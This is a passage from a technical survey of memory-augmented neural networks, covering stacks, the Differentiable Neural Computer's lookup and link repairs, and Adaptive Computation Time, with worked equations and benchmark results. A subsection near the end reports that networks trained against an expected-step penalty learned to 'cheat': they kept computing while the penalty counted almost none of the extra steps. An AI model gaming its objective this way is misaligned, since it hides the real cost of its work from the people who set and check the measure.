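The blend is close to a true push, but the stored 0.9 has become 0.80, and such errors build up over many steps. On one counting task, a network trained on sequences with counts below 20 handled only 43.3 percent of the lengths in a test with counts up to 60. When Joulin and Mikolov rounded its actions to definite ones at test time, it handled all of them. The network had evidently learned a procedure that works but was carrying it out imprecisely.

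They also traced a network with two stacks that predicted strings of $n$ a's followed by $2n$ b's. Both stacks grow during the a's. During the first half of the b's, the first stack shrinks while the second stores a marker and then adds more values on top of it. Once the first stack is empty, the second shrinks, and the marker returns to the top just as the b's should end. In a binary addition network with ten stacks, one stack switched between two values depending on whether there was a carry. Castellini could not find a record of the carry in the Neural Turing Machine's addition trace.

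In *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015) objected that blending levels compresses the stored information, which sacrifices the unbounded memory that makes a stack useful. Their stack keeps each stored vector unchanged and gives it a strength, which pops reduce from the top down. Suppose vector A has strength 0.8 and B, above it, has 0.5. A pop of 0.6 removes all of B's strength and 0.1 of A's, leaving A with 0.7. If the controller then pushes C with strength 0.9, a read adds up the vectors from the top, weighted by strength, until the weights total one. The result is 0.9 C + 0.1 A.

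They built a queue, which releases the oldest item first, in the same way, and attached each memory to an LSTM. They trained the networks on strings of 8 to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of 65 to 128. The network with a stack reversed every string but copied none, and the one with a queue did the opposite. The network with a double-ended queue, which can act as a stack or a queue, did both tasks perfectly. The best LSTMs without an external memory scored 4 percent on reversal and 1 percent on copying.

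Even with a suitable memory, results at first varied greatly with the random starting weights. If the controller begins by popping more than it pushes, each vector disappears before a later read can use it, so training gives the controller almost no signal to push. Starting with a slight bias against popping fixed this.

### Fifteen tasks and five kinds of network

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested the prediction on a much larger scale, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They mainly compared a plain recurrent network, the same network with a Joulin–Mikolov stack, the same network with a tape, an LSTM and a transformer. Training strings had 1 to 40 symbols, and test strings had 41 to 500. The score was the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best run across ten random starting points and several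 other settings. A score of at least 90% counted as generalising.

| Task (level) | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (regular) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Arithmetic with brackets, modulo 5 (context-free) | 41.3 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 59.2 | 32.5 |
| Output a string twice (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
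| Binary addition (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication (context-sensitive) | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols of five kinds (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Guessing scores 50 on the binary tasks and 20 on the arithmetic and sorting tasks. Of the 15 tasks, the plain recurrent network solved only the four regular ones. With a stack, it also solved three of the four context-free tasks, and with a tape, it solved those three plus four of the seven context-sensitive ones.

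The LSTM and the transformer did not fit the hierarchy. An LSTM can use its cells as counters, and sorting symbols of five kinds requires only five counts. (The network that Deleu and Dureau trained on parentheses also needed only a counter, although they described it as emulating a stack.) The transformer passed sorting and a regular task that amounts to comparing the first and last symbols. Its pass on sorting was weak, since a score of 91.9 means about 22 wrong symbols in a test string of average length (270 symbols).

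### Why the right memory helped

The controller of a stack or tape network receives only the current input and the part of the memory it is reading. Its inputs at the 400th symbol are therefore much like those at the 30th, and a rule that works for one can work for the other. The transformer, with its position codes, did not have this advantage. Its first-layer activations at length 50 looked like those from training, but at length 150 they were completely different.

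The memory traces mostly matched the textbook procedures. The stack network did not use its stack on parity. On reversal, it pushed until the input ended and then popped. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed the running result at each opening bracket and popped it at the matching closing one. The tape network's traces were harder to read. Delétang and colleagues did not alter any memory contents to confirm that the networks worked this way.

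They also found a transformer that counted. Its task was to follow steps forward and back around a ring of five positions. Its attention averaged over all the moves, which gives the frequency of each move rather than its count. One extra step forward changes a frequency by 0.05 in a string of 20 moves but by only 0.002 in a string of 500, so the five possible answers become harder to separate as strings get longer. With this method the transformer scored 61.9, where guessing scores 20.

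Besides writing and moving by one cell, the tape network had a built-in action that jumped by exactly the length of the input. After writing a string from left to right, it could use this jump to return the head to the start, which the Neural Turing Machine had to learn to do. *Neural Attention Memory* (Nam and Seo, 2023) later introduced a tape whose head finds its jump target by a learned lookup, and it outperformed the Differentiable Neural Computer on sequences longer than those in training.

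### Where tapes failed

The tape network scored below 60 on binary multiplication and on square roots. When the numbers are twice as long, multiplying by the school method takes about four times as many operations, but the network has only twice as many steps, and more storage cannot make up for the missing ones. It also failed, with a score of 64.4, to find the unknown in an equation modulo 5. The value that the expression must equal comes at the end, so the network has to carry five results at once, one for each possible value of the unknown.

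The best run's score also doesn't show how often training failed. Averaged over the ten starting points, the tape network reached 90 on only two tasks above the regular level, reversing a string and outputting a string twice. It averaged 74.3 on binary addition. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the right sequence of actions is hard to find because it is long. The range of training lengths also mattered. The stack network did not learn to reverse longer strings when its training strings were all shorter than 10 symbols, probably because it memorised the short ones.

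### What the hierarchy leaves out

Delétang and colleagues enlarged the transformer from 5 to 25 layers and trained it for up to ten million steps, with little overall improvement. They suggested that the hierarchy may set hard limits on what scaling can achieve, but one of their additional experiments weakens that suggestion. When the transformer also received its previous output symbols as input, as language models do, it scored 100 on the task of outputting a string twice. A network with a more elaborate stack also solved a context-sensitive task perfectly, even when they cut the stack to a single cell. It presumably packed several symbols into one vector, so success at a level of the hierarchy does not prove that the network uses its memory as the theory describes.

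The tasks also differ from the theory, which concerns machines that accept or reject strings. Delétang and colleagues had the networks produce output strings because there is no general way to generate a sufficient set of strings to reject. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) trains networks to accept or reject directly. Recurrent networks and LSTMs still often beat the transformer, so the main weakness of transformers did not come from the output format.

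The regular level is too coarse to predict how well transformers generalise. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) compares strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. Both languages are regular and look almost alike, but transformers generalise better on one than on the other. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides the regular level into four groups, which correspond roughly to variables that a program sets once, variables that it can overwrite, variables whose new value depends on the old one, and all remaining finite-state problems. Parity belongs to the third group because each 1 flips the stored bit. Transformers are not thought to generalise even on all problems in the second group, and none of the pretrained language models tested, including closed frontier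 models, reliably solved problems in the third.

Part of the difficulty appears even at the lengths used in training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn to track a state fairly efficiently at one fixed length, but need much more data to learn several lengths at once. This suggests that they learn a partly separate solution for each length, whereas a recurrent network reuses one update rule. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), recurrence extended the range of lengths far more than a larger transformer of fixed depth did, but accuracy still fell towards chance on much longer sequences.

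### Teaching every step of a program

All the networks so far learned to use their memory from examples of strings. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) also supplied the procedure. Their network has an LSTM core that runs named programs. At each step, the core receives the current program, its arguments and the values under a few pointers on a scratch pad. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program and the probability of returning to the caller. When it calls a program, an ordinary call stack saves the core's hidden state, and the called program starts with a blank state.

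To add two numbers, for instance, the program ADD calls ADD1, which adds one column and calls CARRY if necessary. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves the pointers one column left. Training used full execution traces, which specify the correct output at every step. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the network added numbers of up to 3,000 digits without error. It learned bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, from 1,216 traces of lists of up to 20 numbers. It sorted lists of up to about 60 numbers, but on longer lists its sweeps took the wrong number of steps.

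Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, traced such failures to the hidden state. A sweep through a long list is one long loop within a single program, so the hidden state can come to encode irrelevant patterns, such as stopping after the number of steps usual in training. They left the architecture essentially unchanged and rewrote the traces so that programs call themselves. ADD now adds one column, moves left and calls itself. The new call starts with a blank hidden state, so it has no record of how many columns came before.

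The sorting network was trained on 100 traces of sorting two-number lists. With recursion in all three loops, it correctly sorted every test list, up to length 90. With recursion only in the outer loop, it correctly sorted 23 percent of three-number lists and no eight-number lists.

### A proof for inputs of any length

Recursion also makes it possible to prove that the network adds correctly. Each call to ADD now runs for a limited number of steps and involves only two adjacent columns, so it can encounter only finitely many sequences of observations. The network always responds to the same sequence in the same way. If it makes the correct move in every case, it adds numbers of any length correctly, because a longer sum only repeats cases already checked.

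Cai and colleagues covered all the cases for addition with 20,181 test problems, assuming two numbers of equal length without leading zeros. The network passed them all. Their version without recursion also made no errors in tests of up to 5,000 digits, but nobody could rule out a failure at a greater length. For quicksort, a single list of ten numbers covered every case, because the network received only the results of comparisons, not the numbers. They also verified a variant of bubble sort and a program that orders the nodes of a graph.

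This is a stronger guarantee than any test on longer inputs can give, and the quicksort network learned from only four traces. But each trace spells out every decision, so generating one requires a program that is already correct. Cai and colleagues also chose the helper programs, the pointers and what the network could observe, and they needed the reference program again to list the cases for the proof. An earlier version of their quicksort generalised just as well in tests, but its extra functions and observations made the cases too hard to work out. The method also fails for inputs such as handwritten digits, whose variations nobody can list.

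The network therefore learned to carry out an algorithm that people had given it, rather than discovering one, and the proof shows that it does so without error. The Neural Turing Machine received only inputs and outputs for its copy task, so it learned a copying procedure without being given one, but nobody has proved that this procedure works at every length.

Execution traces are easy to produce wherever working code already exists. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model whose training included traces from more than 120 million Python functions. But a transformer can use everything earlier in its trace and doesn't start each call from a blank state, so there are again far too many cases to check for this kind of proof.

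## The Differentiable Neural Computer on graphs and block puzzles

A stack restricts which stored item a network can reach next, whereas the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), the successor to the Neural Turing Machine, gives its controller more ways to move around a table of rows. Graves, Wayne and colleagues presented the DNC in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). It answered questions about a map of the London Underground and solved block puzzles, and they described its behaviour on the puzzles as planning. The memory traces support their account of the map questions fairly well, but the claim about planning relies on a probe.

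### Free rows and the order of writing

The Neural Turing Machine stored each list in neighbouring rows, so two lists could overlap. It also had no way to release rows it no longer needed. If the write head jumped elsewhere partway through a list, nothing recorded where the list continued. The DNC keeps the earlier erase-and-add writing and content lookup, but replaces the moves between neighbouring rows with a record of which rows are in use and the order in which it wrote to them.

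Each row $i$ has a usage $u_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, which rises with writing and can fall after reading:

$$u_t(i) = \left[u_{t-1}(i) + w^{w}_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\,w^{w}_{t-1}(i)\right]\psi_t(i), \qquad \psi_t(i) = \prod_r \left(1 - f^r_t\,w^{r}_{t-1}(i)\right)$$

Here $w^w$ is the write weighting, $w^r$ is the weighting of read head $r$, and $f^r_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that the controller sets. If a head has just read a row with full weight and its gate is 1, the row's usage drops to zero. To find space for something new, the DNC sorts the rows from least to most used. If $\phi(j)$ is the $j$-th row in that order, its allocation weight is

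$$a_t(\phi(j)) = \left(1 - u_t(\phi(j))\right)\prod_{i<j} u_t(\phi(i))$$

Three rows with usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all the weight goes to the row with the lowest usage, wherever it is in memory. The controller can also write to a row it finds by content, or not write at all. In one test, a DNC with ten rows copied ten lists, one after another, containing 50 vectors in total. The trace showed the network freeing rows as it read them and then reusing them.

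The order of writing goes into a link matrix $L$. The entry $L(i,j)$ is close to 1 if the network wrote to row $i$ straight after row $j$. The update uses a second weighting, $p_t$, which marks the row written last:

$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

$$L_t(i,j) = \left(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\right)L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^w_t(i)\,p_{t-1}(j)$$

If the network writes to row 7 and its next write is to row 3, then $L(3,7)$ becomes 1, however many steps pass between the two writes. Multiplying a read weighting by $L$ moves it from row 7 to row 3, and multiplying by the transpose moves it back. Each read head has three weights, called read modes, that add up to one and set how much it follows the links forwards, follows them backwards or looks up a row by content. The modes also help with interpretation, because they show whether a head is working through a list or searching.

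### One journey on the Underground

Graves and colleagues gave the DNC each graph as a series of triples containing a start, a destination and a label for the connection. They trained it on random graphs with random labels, beginning with small ones, and then tested it on the Underground map without further training. In the traversal task, the DNC receives a starting station and a series of lines, and must output every connection along the way.

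To identify a connection, the network has to search for a station and a line together, because different connections can share a label. Victoria to Green Park and Green Park to Oxford Circus are both labelled "Victoria line north".

The run analysed in detail used seven stations and 18 triples. The DNC wrote each triple to its own row and then stored the query, which started at Victoria and gave seven directions: Victoria line north twice, Central east, Northern south, Piccadilly west, Bakerloo north and Central east. It received no input while answering. One read head followed the forward links to retrieve the directions in order, while the other used content lookup to find the connections.

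The first lookup needs a key with Victoria as the start, "Victoria line north" as the label and a blank destination. If each part of a triple takes up an equal, separate share of the row, the cosine similarity between the key and the triple for Victoria to Green Park is $2/(\sqrt2\,\sqrt3)$, or about 0.82. The triple for Green Park to Oxford Circus matches only the line and scores 0.41. With a key strength of 10, the right row gets about 59 times as much weight as the wrong one.

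The read returns the whole triple, including the missing destination, Green Park. The controller outputs the triple and can use Green Park as the start of the next key. Six more lookups lead to Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Leicester Square, Piccadilly Circus, Oxford Circus again and Tottenham Court Road again.

To check this account, Graves and colleagues trained a linear probe on 40,000 vectors that the network had written to memory. The probe decoded the last key as a triple without a destination, and the row that the head then read as the complete triple. The design also partly answers whether the network uses this information, because the key determines which row the head reads during a content lookup. The trace does not show how the controller turns one result into the next key.

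A second experiment supports the idea that each triple has its own row. The researchers took a network trained with 256 rows and varied the number of rows and the number of triples. Larger graphs needed correspondingly more rows, and the network could use rows added after training.

### Strong and weak results on graphs

The DNC was right on 98.8 percent of random seven-step journeys across a map with 84 triples. The best LSTM from an extensive search by Graves and colleagues averaged only 37 percent on the first and easiest traversal lesson, after almost two million training examples.

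The network also answered questions about family relations. It received a family tree of 54 triples and a question such as who Freya's maternal great-uncle was, and it answered 81.8 percent of questions about four-step relations correctly. The input never defined the 400 relation labels, so the network had to learn their meanings in its weights and look up the particular family in its memory.

In the shortest-path task, the network receives two stations, gets ten planning steps without input, and must then output a shortest route. It succeeded on only 55.3 percent of the four-step routes, a weak result given that the setup limited each move to connections leaving the current station. The training was also lenient, since the network could pass a lesson once 80 percent of its routes were at most one step too long.

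Graves and colleagues suggested, based on a recording of the memory accesses, that the network explored outwards from both stations until it found a connecting path. That would be a search algorithm, but the network missed nearly half of the routes, so if it used this algorithm, it did so unreliably.

### The block puzzle and the claim of a plan

The block puzzle, Mini-SHRDLU, has a three-by-three board and up to six numbered blocks. A move takes the top block from one column and puts it on another. The network receives up to ten goals, each with a letter and up to six constraints, such as "block 6 below block 2". It can start moving blocks only after a cue names one of these goals at random. It learned by reinforcement, from a score based on how many constraints its moves satisfied, without being shown correct moves. In 20 training runs of each kind of network, only the DNC completed the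 series of lessons.

The DNC wrote each goal to a group of rows and returned to the right group after the cue. Graves and colleagues tested whether these rows already contained a decision about how to move. For each of 800 episodes, they identified the rows that the heads read when the cue arrived, then averaged the contents of those rows from just after they were last written, up to about 60 steps before the first move, into one vector. A linear classifier predicted the first move from this vector with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent when using only the frequency of each move. They concluded that the network had stored its decision before acting and had therefore "learned to make a plan".

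The result shows that the stored goal contains considerable information about the first move. But the 17 percent baseline is too weak to show that the network had already chosen a move. The best first move depends on the goal and the starting board, and the network had access to the board while it was storing the goal. If it stored the constraints along with some features of the board, the classifier might predict a likely first move from them. A better comparison would train the same classifier on the raw constraints and the board. That classifier would probably score below 89 percent, because the right move depends on combinations of constraints, but Graves and colleagues did not report this comparison.

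The network might choose and store a move without later using it. After the cue, the network reads the goal again and still receives the board as input, so it could work out the first move afresh. It would usually reach the same move, so the probe would succeed even if the stored move had no effect. To show that the stored move matters, an experimenter would have to change it while leaving the constraints intact, then check whether the network makes the changed move. Researchers later ran tests of this kind on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

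In *Differentiable neural computers*, a blog post about the work, Wayne and Graves (2016) compared the stored goals to subroutines, one of which the network then executes. The probe doesn't support a claim this strong, because a subroutine is a stored procedure and the memory might hold only constraints as data. The procedure for satisfying them could be entirely in the controller's weights.

### More planning steps

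The number of planning steps was fixed at ten, regardless of the graph's size. Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024), in *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, suspected that this limited what the network could learn. They trained DNCs to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 75 edges, giving some networks ten planning steps, some a larger fixed number, and some $n$ steps for a graph with $n$ edges. They then tested the networks on larger graphs and with 0 to 300 planning steps.

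The networks trained with ten steps worked only with roughly 5 to 15 steps, and did poorly on large graphs. The accuracy of the successful networks trained with $n$ steps was low with too few steps, rose sharply at about $n$ and then levelled off. These networks also generalised better to larger graphs. Networks trained with the largest fixed number of steps came closest to their accuracy but took four times as long to train.

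Shamshoum and colleagues explain the benefit with complexity theory. They assume a DNC is faster than a Turing machine by at most a bounded factor, so a fixed number of steps cannot be enough for a problem whose running time grows with its size. This argument is loose because the factor may not be bounded. One content lookup compares the key with every row, which takes a Turing machine more steps as the memory grows.

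One of their own results also complicates the explanation. They trained a network with $n^2$ planning steps, but training was so slow that they had to stop after 3 percent of the final lesson. The network still did better on large graphs than those with fewer steps, and it reached its plateau after a nearly constant number of steps. The long planning phase therefore helped in training, although the finished network did not need most of it. One possible reason is that the training routes had at most five edges, so a search that followed many edges at once would need only a few rounds. Two networks with the same design and task also reached the plateau at very different times, so the start of the plateau does not measure how long the problem must take.

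A planning phase that grew with the input also helped the network find the smallest polygon around a set of points, but it didn't help with associative recall, where ten steps were enough. It helped much less with finding the smallest set of edges whose removal splits a graph. The best known algorithm for that problem takes roughly $n^2$ steps, and a planning phase of similar length made the network very hard to train.

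### Learning to hold an answer

In these experiments, the loss counts only the network's output during the answer phase. A network that always gets ten planning steps can therefore learn a routine that has the answer ready at step ten but would corrupt it at step eleven. Training with $n$ steps does not entirely prevent this, because a graph of a given size always gets the same number. Shamshoum and colleagues found that some networks trained with $n$ steps also worked only near their usual number of steps and failed on larger inputs, though they differed from the successful networks only in their random seed.

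To repair these networks, they continued training them with a random number of extra planning steps, drawn from a geometric distribution, so that planning ends with the same probability after each extra step. For an input of size 50, they used a probability of roughly 6 percent per step, which ends planning within 50 extra steps 95 percent of the time. The time a network has already been running doesn't help predict when it will have to answer, so the best strategy is to find the answer and keep it available.

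On associative recall and shortest paths, the additional training produced a plateau and improved accuracy on larger inputs. As a control, Shamshoum and colleagues trained the same networks with a fixed number of extra steps, equal to the average of the random numbers. The fixed steps made little difference, so the improvement came from the randomness, not the additional time. The plateau shows that the answer stays the same over further steps, although the rest of the network's internal state may keep changing.

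Another approach is to restrict the controller. A program's loop returns to the same few states on every pass, however long the input is, but a controller's hidden state can drift into values it never had in training. *State-Space Constraints Improve the Generalization of the Differentiable Neural Computer* (Ofner and Kern, 2021) compresses or regularises the controller's state to encourage such loops. Both methods improved generalisation to longer inputs on some algorithmic tasks.

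### Why a larger memory blurs the lookup

Larger graphs need more memory rows as well as more time. The 2016 traversal experiment suggested that rows could be added after training, but Ofner and Kern saw performance fall when they did this, especially on harder tasks. When Shamshoum and colleagues enlarged the memory of a shortest-path network from 200 to 1,000 rows, its accuracy fell almost to zero, even on small graphs that had fitted into the original memory.

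They traced the problem to the softmax in the content lookup. Suppose that one row matches the key exactly, with a similarity of 1, and all the others have a similarity of 0. With key strength $\beta$ and $N$ rows, the matching row gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N - 1}$$

Each extra row, even an empty one, adds a little to the denominator. At $\beta = 8$, the matching row gets 93.7 percent of the weight among 200 rows but only 74.9 percent among 1,000. In a search, each key depends on what the network has just read, so the errors build up.

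Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution is unavoidable when the scores stay within a fixed range. The softmax divides all the scores by a temperature $\theta$, and a lower temperature makes it sharper. If the highest and lowest of $n$ scores differ by at most $\delta$, no item can get more than $e^{\delta/\theta}/n$ of the weight. In a DNC, the similarities lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ acts as $1/\theta$, so the limit is $e^{2\beta}/N$. The controller could compensate with a larger $\beta$, but it has no input that indicates the memory's size, and its training never rewarded such an adjustment.

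Shamshoum and colleagues make the adjustment from outside by dividing $\beta$ by a number $\tau$ below 1. They found by trial that 0.85 worked well for a memory twice the original size and 0.65 for one five times the size. In the example with one exact match, the effect would be as follows.

| Rows | Weight on the match at $\beta = 8$ | After dividing $\beta$ by $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (as in training) | 93.7% | no change needed |
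| 400 | 88.2% | 96.8% with $\tau = 0.85$ |
| 1,000 | 74.9% | 99.6% with $\tau = 0.65$ |

These values make the lookup sharper than it was in training. To restore exactly 93.7 percent among 1,000 rows, $\beta$ would have to rise by only the logarithm of 999/199, about 1.6, which corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.83. The right $\tau$ depends on $\beta$, which changes from step to step, so a single $\tau$ cannot be right for every step.

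Rescaling restored most of the accuracy on large graphs, but some accuracy was still lost on small ones. Shamshoum and colleagues therefore started each test with the memory at its original size. Whenever the network had used more than 65 percent of the rows, they doubled the memory and multiplied $\tau$ by 0.85.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gives more evidence for a logarithmic correction. For attention to single out one item among $n$, the item's score lead over the others, divided by the temperature, must exceed about $\log n$. In a card-matching task with weights set by hand, a temperature chosen for 8 cards began to fail at 48. When the inverse temperature grew with the logarithm of the number of card pairs, every answer was correct for up to 364 cards.

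Mohsenvand also trained networks to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16. With a soft reading, they were right only 42 percent of the time on sets of 4,096. Accuracy rose to at least 99.96 percent with the same weights and a temperature of zero, which keeps only the best match and any ties. The networks had learned the right comparisons, but the soft reading caused errors. Rounding the actions of Joulin and Mikolov's stack similarly fixed a counting procedure.

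Veličković and colleagues warn, however, that setting a trained transformer's temperature to zero can reduce its accuracy, because a wrong item may get the highest score when the input is larger.

### Repairs to the lookup and the links

Some of the blur was present even at the original memory size. Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers*, found that the content lookup compares the key with the whole row, including the data to be retrieved. Suppose the network marks the start of a list by setting one entry of a row to 1, and the same row holds eight data values of 1 or −1. A key that contains only the mark has a similarity of 1/3 to this row, because the data make the row's vector three times as long as the mark alone would. With $\beta = 8$ and 199 other rows at similarity 0, the marked row gets 6.7 percent of the weight. They fixed this by letting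 the controller emit a mask that nearly removes the unknown entries from both the key and the rows before the comparison.

Freeing a row caused another problem, because it lowered the row's usage but left its contents in place. A lookup for the mark at the start of a new list could therefore find the mark of an old list instead. Csordás and Schmidhuber multiply the contents of each row by the same factor $\psi_t(i)$ that lowers its usage, so freeing a row also wipes it.

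The link matrix blurs as well. If each write puts only 0.9 of its weight on the intended row, a new link has a strength of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stray weight from later writes weakens the link further. The losses multiply when the network follows several links in a row, so after five links of strength 0.81, only 35 percent of the weight is still on the right path. The repair sharpens the resulting weights, as the Neural Turing Machine did after each shift.

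They tested these repairs on a task of copying up to 14 lists in succession, each of up to eight vectors, with a memory of only 16 rows. The original DNC failed, while a version with wiping and sharpening solved the task. The read modes showed that with wiping alone, the network hardly used the links and relied on content lookup, perhaps with a learned counter as the key. With sharpening as well, it followed the links through every list. A network can therefore have a link matrix without using it, and a method based on a counter might fail on lists longer than those in training.

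The repairs also helped on bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about short, computer-generated stories. Graves and colleagues had reported an error of 3.8 percent for their best network, but the average over 20 training runs was 16.7 percent. Masking and wiping reduced the average to 9.5 percent. Adding sharpening raised it to 11.0 percent, probably because these questions seldom require the network to read words in the order it wrote them.

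Csordás and Schmidhuber also inserted three blank steps before every answer, because some questions need several lookups in a row. In one story, for example, Brian and Bernhard are lions and Bernhard is white, and the question is what colour Brian is. Every version still got more than half of the questions of this type wrong. The blank steps alone made little difference, since their unrepaired DNC also had them and its average error was 16.9 percent, about the same as in the original experiments.

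### Exact matching

With exact matching, adding rows need not affect a lookup. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, took this approach after finding that a DNC could learn to find the minimum of a short array but did not do so reliably for much longer ones. Leon's network reads from an external memory with a lookup temperature of 0.0001, so each read returns almost exactly one cell. It can find the minimum of any array that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing, because Leon set the weights by hand to carry out a known algorithm.

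He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, kept a learned controller and designed only the memory by hand. Each record in this memory includes the reading of one or more clocks, which are counters that run through a fixed cycle. The controller can move these clocks forwards or backwards. A lookup returns the latest record with the requested reading, or nothing if there is none. To reverse a string, the controller moves a clock forwards as it stores the symbols and backwards as it outputs them.

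The controller receives only the record that the lookup finds, not the clock's reading, so it encounters the same few situations in a long string as in a short one. He and Wu proved that lengthening the cycle changes nothing on inputs that the shorter cycle could already handle, whereas extra rows in a DNC dilute every content lookup. They trained a controller on strings of at most five symbols, and when they gave it longer cycles, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

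## Adaptive Computation Time: learning how many steps to take

Shamshoum and colleagues chose by hand the rule for how the Differentiable Neural Computer's planning time grows with the size of its input graph. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already proposed a way for a network to learn how many steps to spend on each input. His method (ACT) adds one output to a recurrent network and one term to its loss. He suggested that the learned step counts could show how a network solves a problem and where the boundaries lie in its data. The counts are weaker evidence about the algorithm than he hoped, because networks with a small fixed number of steps can solve some of the same tasks.

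### How the network decides when to stop

With ACT, a recurrent network can update its state several times before moving on to the next input, using the same weights each time. A flag marks the first update, so the network can distinguish a repeated input from further work on the same one. After the $n$-th update at input $t$, a halting unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current state $s_t^n$:

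$$h_t^n = \sigma(W_h s_t^n + b_h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets $W_h$ and $b_h$. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first step where the total reaches $1-\epsilon$:

$$N(t) = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_t^n \geq 1-\epsilon\Big\}$$

Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Without this allowance the network could never stop after a single step, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

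Each step before the last has its halting value as its weight $p_t^n$, and the last step gets the remainder:

$$R(t) = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N(t)-1} h_t^n$$

The weights sum to one. The state that the network carries to the next input is a weighted average over the steps:

$$s_t = p_t^1 s_t^1 + p_t^2 s_t^2 + \dots + p_t^{N(t)} s_t^{N(t)}$$

The final output $y_t$ averages the outputs of the separate steps, $y_t^n$, with the same weights.

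For example, suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 (remainder) |

The total passes 0.99 at the third step, so the network takes three steps. If its outputs at these steps are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the final output is 0.06 + 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.54. The third output has the smallest weight, 0.2, even though it results from the most computation.

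Averaging gives the loss a usable gradient, as soft reading does for a memory, but it assumes that a blend of two states is a meaningful state. Graves expected training to put nearly all the weight on one step, which would make the assumption irrelevant. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, found that this did not happen in image classifiers trained with a version of ACT, which had come to depend on the average. Accuracy fell by at least 5 percent when they stopped each computation at the first halting value above 0.5 and used only that step's result.

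### The cost of a step

Without a reason to stop, a network tends to keep computing for as long as it can. Graves therefore charges a ponder cost for each input and adds the total to the loss:

$$\rho_t = N(t) + R(t), \qquad \hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau \sum_t \rho_t$$

In the example, the ponder cost is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The experimenter has to choose the time penalty $\tau$, which sets the weight of computation relative to error. The ponder cost includes the remainder because the number of steps is a whole number, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The remainder changes smoothly with the halting values, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

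The sum of the two still jumps when the number of steps changes. Suppose the first halting value in the example rises from 0.3 while the others stay the same. The remainder shrinks by the same amount, and the cost falls from 3.2 towards 3.01. When the first value reaches 0.49, the first two values total 0.99, so the network stops after two steps. The remainder becomes 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, and the cost drops from 3.01 to 2.51. An early version of Graves's paper wrongly described the cost as smooth, and he corrected this after other researchers pointed out the jumps.

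His training procedure ignores them by treating $N(t)$ as a constant. For every step before the last, the slope of the full loss is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial h_t^n} = g_y \cdot (y_t^n - y_t^N) + g_s \cdot (s_t^n - s_t^N) - \tau$$

Here $g_y$ and $g_s$ are the slopes of the original loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the averaged output and the averaged state, and $N$ is short for $N(t)$.

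Raising an early halting value moves weight from the last step to that earlier step. The first two terms give the effect on the error, through the current output and through the state carried forward, and $-\tau$ is the reduction in the time penalty. If the last step's results are better by enough to outweigh $\tau$, training lowers the early halting values, and eventually the total reaches the threshold only after another step.

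The slope does not reflect what that extra step would contribute, because the network has not run it. The slope for the last halting value is exactly zero. If a network stops after one step on every input, its first step is also its last, so the halting unit gets no gradient and training does not directly encourage a second step.

### How networks cheated on expected time

Graves also considered penalizing the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step given that the network had not stopped earlier. Networks trained this way learned to "cheat" by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero while they went on computing, and then producing a high value to stop.

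Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network takes ten. The tenth step has a weight of only 0.02, but the network can compensate by making that step's output very large. An output 500 times the size of the first would contribute about ten times as much to the average. If the penalty is $N + R$ instead, the same halting values give 10.02, which reflects the ten steps taken.

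### Results on four artificial tasks

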